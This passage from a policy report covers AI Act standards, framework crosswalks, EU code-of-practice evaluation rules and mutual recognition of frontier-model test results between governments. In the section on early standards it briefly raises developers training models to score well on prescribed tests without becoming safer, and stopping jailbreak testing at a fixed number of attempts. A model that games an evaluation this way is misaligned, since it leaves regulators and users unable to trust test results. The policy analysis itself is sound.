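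EN 18286, the first standard for the AI Act, shows how long this can take. The Commission requested it in 2023. The enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, it took legal effect on 14 October, almost a year after the enquiry began and more than three years after the request. At Lord Tarassenko's rate of three generations of frontier models a year, developers released about nine generations between the request and the standard taking effect.

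### The standards at the end of 2026

EN 18286 covers the quality management system required of providers of high-risk AI, such as a company selling software that screens job applicants. Neither it nor the other finished standards explain how to test a foundation model for dangerous capabilities.

| Standard | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI | Published in 2023 |
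| ISO/IEC 42006 | Requirements for bodies that certify such management | Published in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Testing AI | Under development in July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 25870 | What data an AI incident report should contain | Under development in July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging what an AI system does | Final draft in June 2026 |
| EN 18286 | Quality management under the AI Act | In legal effect since October 2026 |
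| prEN 18228 | Risk management under the AI Act | Sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging under the AI Act | At enquiry in June 2026 |

Most of these entries come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet. It counts 44 published standards from the ISO/IEC committee and 48 in preparation. The testing series matters most to AI institutes.

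A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a company has procedures for managing its AI. It doesn't test the company's models, and two companies with the same certificate may sell models with very different capabilities. The standard also doesn't satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. The Commission says the standard's goals and definitions differ from the Act's, which is why it asked for EN 18286.

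The European standards are late. CEN and CENELEC were due to deliver them by August 2025 (Euronews, 2025). Adam Leon Smith attributes the delay to complex subjects, limited resources, an unusually large and diverse committee, and legal requirements that no existing standard covered. In October 2025 the two organisations decided to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts and to skip the formal vote on any draft that passed its enquiry. They aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

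According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), if a standard skips the formal vote to save time, the committee will address comments from the enquiry only in the next version. A country could therefore spot a fault during the enquiry and still see it in the published text. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the measures to speed up the work could undermine consensus.

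Lawmakers have since amended the AI Act to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The amendment gives the late standards as one reason, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). But the new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if some standards still aren't ready.

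Foundation models are outside this programme, because the Commission requested standards only for high-risk systems. Someone could propose a European standard for testing foundation models, but according to ETUC, the technical board of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request in September 2025. The pause was to last until the requested standards had reached the enquiry stage. An institute with a test method ready for standardisation would probably do better to take it to ISO/IEC first, and CEN and CENELEC can later adopt the international standard in full.

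Governments outside Europe may struggle even to follow the European work, because the committee doesn't publish its minutes or list of participants. The Commission has defended this on grounds of data protection and copyright. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness. For now, an allied government needs its own expert in the meetings or help from a friendly government that has one there.

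### Crosswalks

Two countries with different frameworks can write a crosswalk, a table that matches each part of one framework with the nearest part of the other. In October 2023, the United States and Singapore published one for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and AI Verify, a Singaporean framework that combines technical tests with checks on a company's procedures. A company that has worked through AI Verify can use the crosswalk to see which parts of the American framework it has already covered.

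The United States and Japan followed in 2024, matching NIST's framework with Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. They compared the terminology first. Both frameworks require safety, for example, but describe it slightly differently.

| | NIST's framework | Japan's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| What to protect | Human life, health, property and the environment | Life, body and property, and also the mind and the environment |
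| What to do | Make sure the system doesn't endanger these under defined conditions | Avoid harming these when developing, providing or using AI |

Suppose a company has tested its chatbot for dangerous medical advice and wants to sell it in Japan and the United States. Those tests count towards safety under both countries' frameworks. But if the company never checked whether long conversations harm users' mental health, the omission is obvious from the Japanese wording, while an American reader might not think of mental health as part of "health".

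Neither framework specifies how many conversations to test or how many bad answers are too many, so the company can't get those numbers from the crosswalk. Crosswalks therefore save companies paperwork but don't make test results interchangeable. They also need to be updated when the frameworks change. Japan updated its guidelines in 2025, and that year the Trump administration told NIST to revise its framework.

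A crosswalk between test protocols would be more useful to AI institutes. It could match the entries in two institutes' records, such as token budgets, treatment of refusals and checks on the model judge, and mark those that don't correspond. Two institutes could write one in a few weeks without a vote.

### Evaluation under the EU code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Few such protocols exist, so the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, provides the detail. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Following the code helps a developer show that it complies with the Act, but only following a harmonised standard gives it a legal presumption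 of compliance.

According to the Network's best practice document, the code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result reflects the model and not a fault in the set-up, such as the cut-off answers in the Network's first joint exercise. External validity means the result holds outside the test. An evaluation is reproducible if another team can repeat it and get much the same result.

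Under the code, 20 working days is a reasonable minimum for most evaluations, and evaluators should get suitable access, including to versions with few safeguards when a test needs them. A government that gets three weeks with a model before release has only 15 working days, so its test may fall short of the code's standard for a developer's own team.

Besides testing a model themselves, signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions. A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early and openly but found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception could become a loophole, because a signatory that sets demanding security conditions will find fewer evaluators able to meet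 them.

A test done outside Europe can probably count as a developer's external evaluation under the code. The code doesn't require evaluators to be based in the EU, and AISI meets its requirements for independence and skills. Suppose AISI tests an American model for cyber capabilities in October and the developer launches it in Europe in November. The developer could submit AISI's report to the AI Office, as long as AISI had agreed and had tested the same version, or one close enough for the result to still apply. A classified American test would be much harder to use, since the AI Office couldn't read it.

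Even then, the AI Office would accept the report only as evidence. The developer stays responsible for its own assessment, and the Office can still test the model itself. On 29 August 2026 the Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers, and some of the questions were about independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It is unconfirmed whether the Office has accepted a foreign institute's test.

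### Mutual recognition of other products

Under mutual recognition, countries go further and accept each other's test results or certificates in place of their own. In the simpler form, both countries keep their own rules but let approved testers abroad check products against them. The EU and the United States signed such an agreement in 1998, covering telecoms equipment among other products. Under it, a European laboratory can certify that a radio meets American rules. In the more demanding form, each country accepts the other's rules as good enough.

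These arrangements usually depend on four conditions:

- The requirements are the same or equivalent, or the tester abroad applies the importing country's rules.
- Each side has reason to trust the other's testers. Usually an accreditation body has inspected the laboratory against a common standard such as ISO/IEC 17025, and accreditation bodies review one another.
- Authorities keep checking products after they go on sale and tell each other about failures.
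- Either side can suspend recognition, for one laboratory or for a whole group of products.

Governments do use the right to suspend. In 2002 the EU suspended the electrical safety part of its 1998 agreement with the United States, because American regulators had not accepted European testers. The part on drug factories did better, but only after the two sides rewrote it in 2017. The American drug regulator then assessed the inspectorates of all 28 EU countries one by one and finished in July 2019. Those inspectorates had decades of experience and a settled idea of what counts as a clean factory.

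The Common Criteria arrangement is the closest precedent for AI. About thirty countries, including the United States, Japan and France, use it to recognise certificates for the security of IT products such as smart cards and firewalls. Some members issue certificates and others only accept them, which would suit countries that use foundation models but don't test them. Since 2014 members have generally recognised only certificates based on fairly light testing or on detailed requirements they wrote together. Governments that had cooperated on IT security for years still wanted to do their own checks for sensitive uses.

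### How far frontier testing meets these conditions

| Condition | State of frontier testing in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Equivalent requirements | Not met. The EU has legal duties, while the American and British institutes test by agreement with developers |
| Trusted testers | Partly met. The leading institutes know each other's work, but no established scheme accredits them |
| Checks after release | Partly met. Institutes retest some models, but a developer can change a model without changing its name |
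| Right to suspend | Easy to write into an agreement, but there is no recognition yet to suspend |

Different legal systems are a smaller obstacle than they seem, because each country can decide for itself how to act on a shared result. But the countries do have to agree on what they are measuring.

Trust in testers is harder to extend beyond a few institutes. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that fewer than 40 per cent of the 24 countries they assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits. ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't help, because it applies to bodies that certify a company's management system. The AI Act lets testers from outside the EU certify some high-risk products if their country has an agreement with the EU, but it has no similar provision for foundation models.

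Checks after release are a bigger problem for models than for smart cards, because a certified card stays the same while a model may get new tools, a longer memory or weaker filters a month after its test. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend reviewing each major version and retesting after any correction. A recognised result would therefore need an expiry date, and the developer would have to report changes that could affect it. Six months might be a reasonable limit for a capability test, because better tools and prompts can make even an unchanged model more capable.

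### Standardising early or waiting

The main attraction of early standards is that they would reduce duplicate testing. Suppose six governments each want 20 working days with a model, and the developer assigns two engineers to support each government, for a total of 240 engineer-days. If one government did the full test and the other five each spent three days checking it, the total would fall to 70. Smaller companies would benefit most, since they have few engineers to spare.

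Standards also turn vague promises into duties. National authorities could recognise them, which would give the Paris signatories requirements to comply with. A government buying an AI system could write a testing standard into the contract, and a court could use the standard to decide whether a developer had been careless.

Waiting to set standards is safer because the methods are still changing. A standard based on the Network's 2025 exercise could have fixed a token limit far too low for later models. A standard that named AISI's Zero Energy network as the reference test would already fail to distinguish between the strongest models.

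A weak standard could also discourage developers from testing beyond what it requires. Under the European system, if a company followed the standard, an authority has to prove that it still broke the law. If the standard called for ten attempts at a jailbreak, a developer could stop at ten and be fairly safe legally, even if an attacker would obviously try a thousand. Its competitors would have little commercial reason to do more. Developers could also train a model to do well on the prescribed test, which would raise its score without making it safer.

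Waiting for standards has drawbacks too, as the delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties shows. A government that wants rules for foundation models before 2030 should write them so they can take effect without a finished standard.

These arguments apply to different parts of a test. Standards bodies could start now on standards for recording the model's version, reporting uncertainty, checking a model judge against human judges and protecting test questions, because evaluators have no reason to expect these practices to go out of date soon. Specific tasks, token budgets and pass marks change too fast for a process that takes years, so institutes should keep them in a separate list and revise it every few months. ISO and IEC also publish technical specifications, which suit subjects that are still developing. These specifications need a two-thirds vote and are reviewed within three years, compared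 with five for a full standard.

### Recognising methods before results

Allied governments could also begin by recognising each other's methods. For example, Institute A would state that Institute B's way of testing for cyber capabilities meets A's requirements, without having to accept any particular score. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also recommend starting with methods for cooperation that includes China.

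Two institutes could proceed in four steps, each of which they could stop at:

1. They compare written protocols and publish a crosswalk that lists the differences.
2. They test the same open-weight model separately, without seeing each other's results. Laboratories in other fields do this regularly and call it proficiency testing. The institutes agree in advance how large a gap they will tolerate, and they investigate anything larger.
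3. Each accepts the other's results as evidence but can ask for the logs or run its own test.
4. For an agreed list of routine tests, each accepts the other's result instead of testing again, until the result expires or one side suspends the arrangement.

In the second step, the institutes should deliberately include faults, such as a broken tool or a solution file left in the test environment. An institute that reports the fault gives its partner much better reason to trust it than a matching score would.

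The United States has an interest in this approach even though it rejects global rules. If allies accepted the American centre's results, American companies would face fewer foreign tests, which fits the centre's orders to guard against burdensome regulation abroad. But the centre no longer publishes results on named models, and it would have to show its partners those results and enough of the method for them to check the results.

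Recognising another government's results also removes the second team that might have caught the first team's mistake. For a routine test of whether a model refuses requests in French, the time saved justifies that risk. For a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, missing a finding could be far worse than spending time on a second test. Allies should keep duplicating tests like that even after they have come to trust each other's methods.
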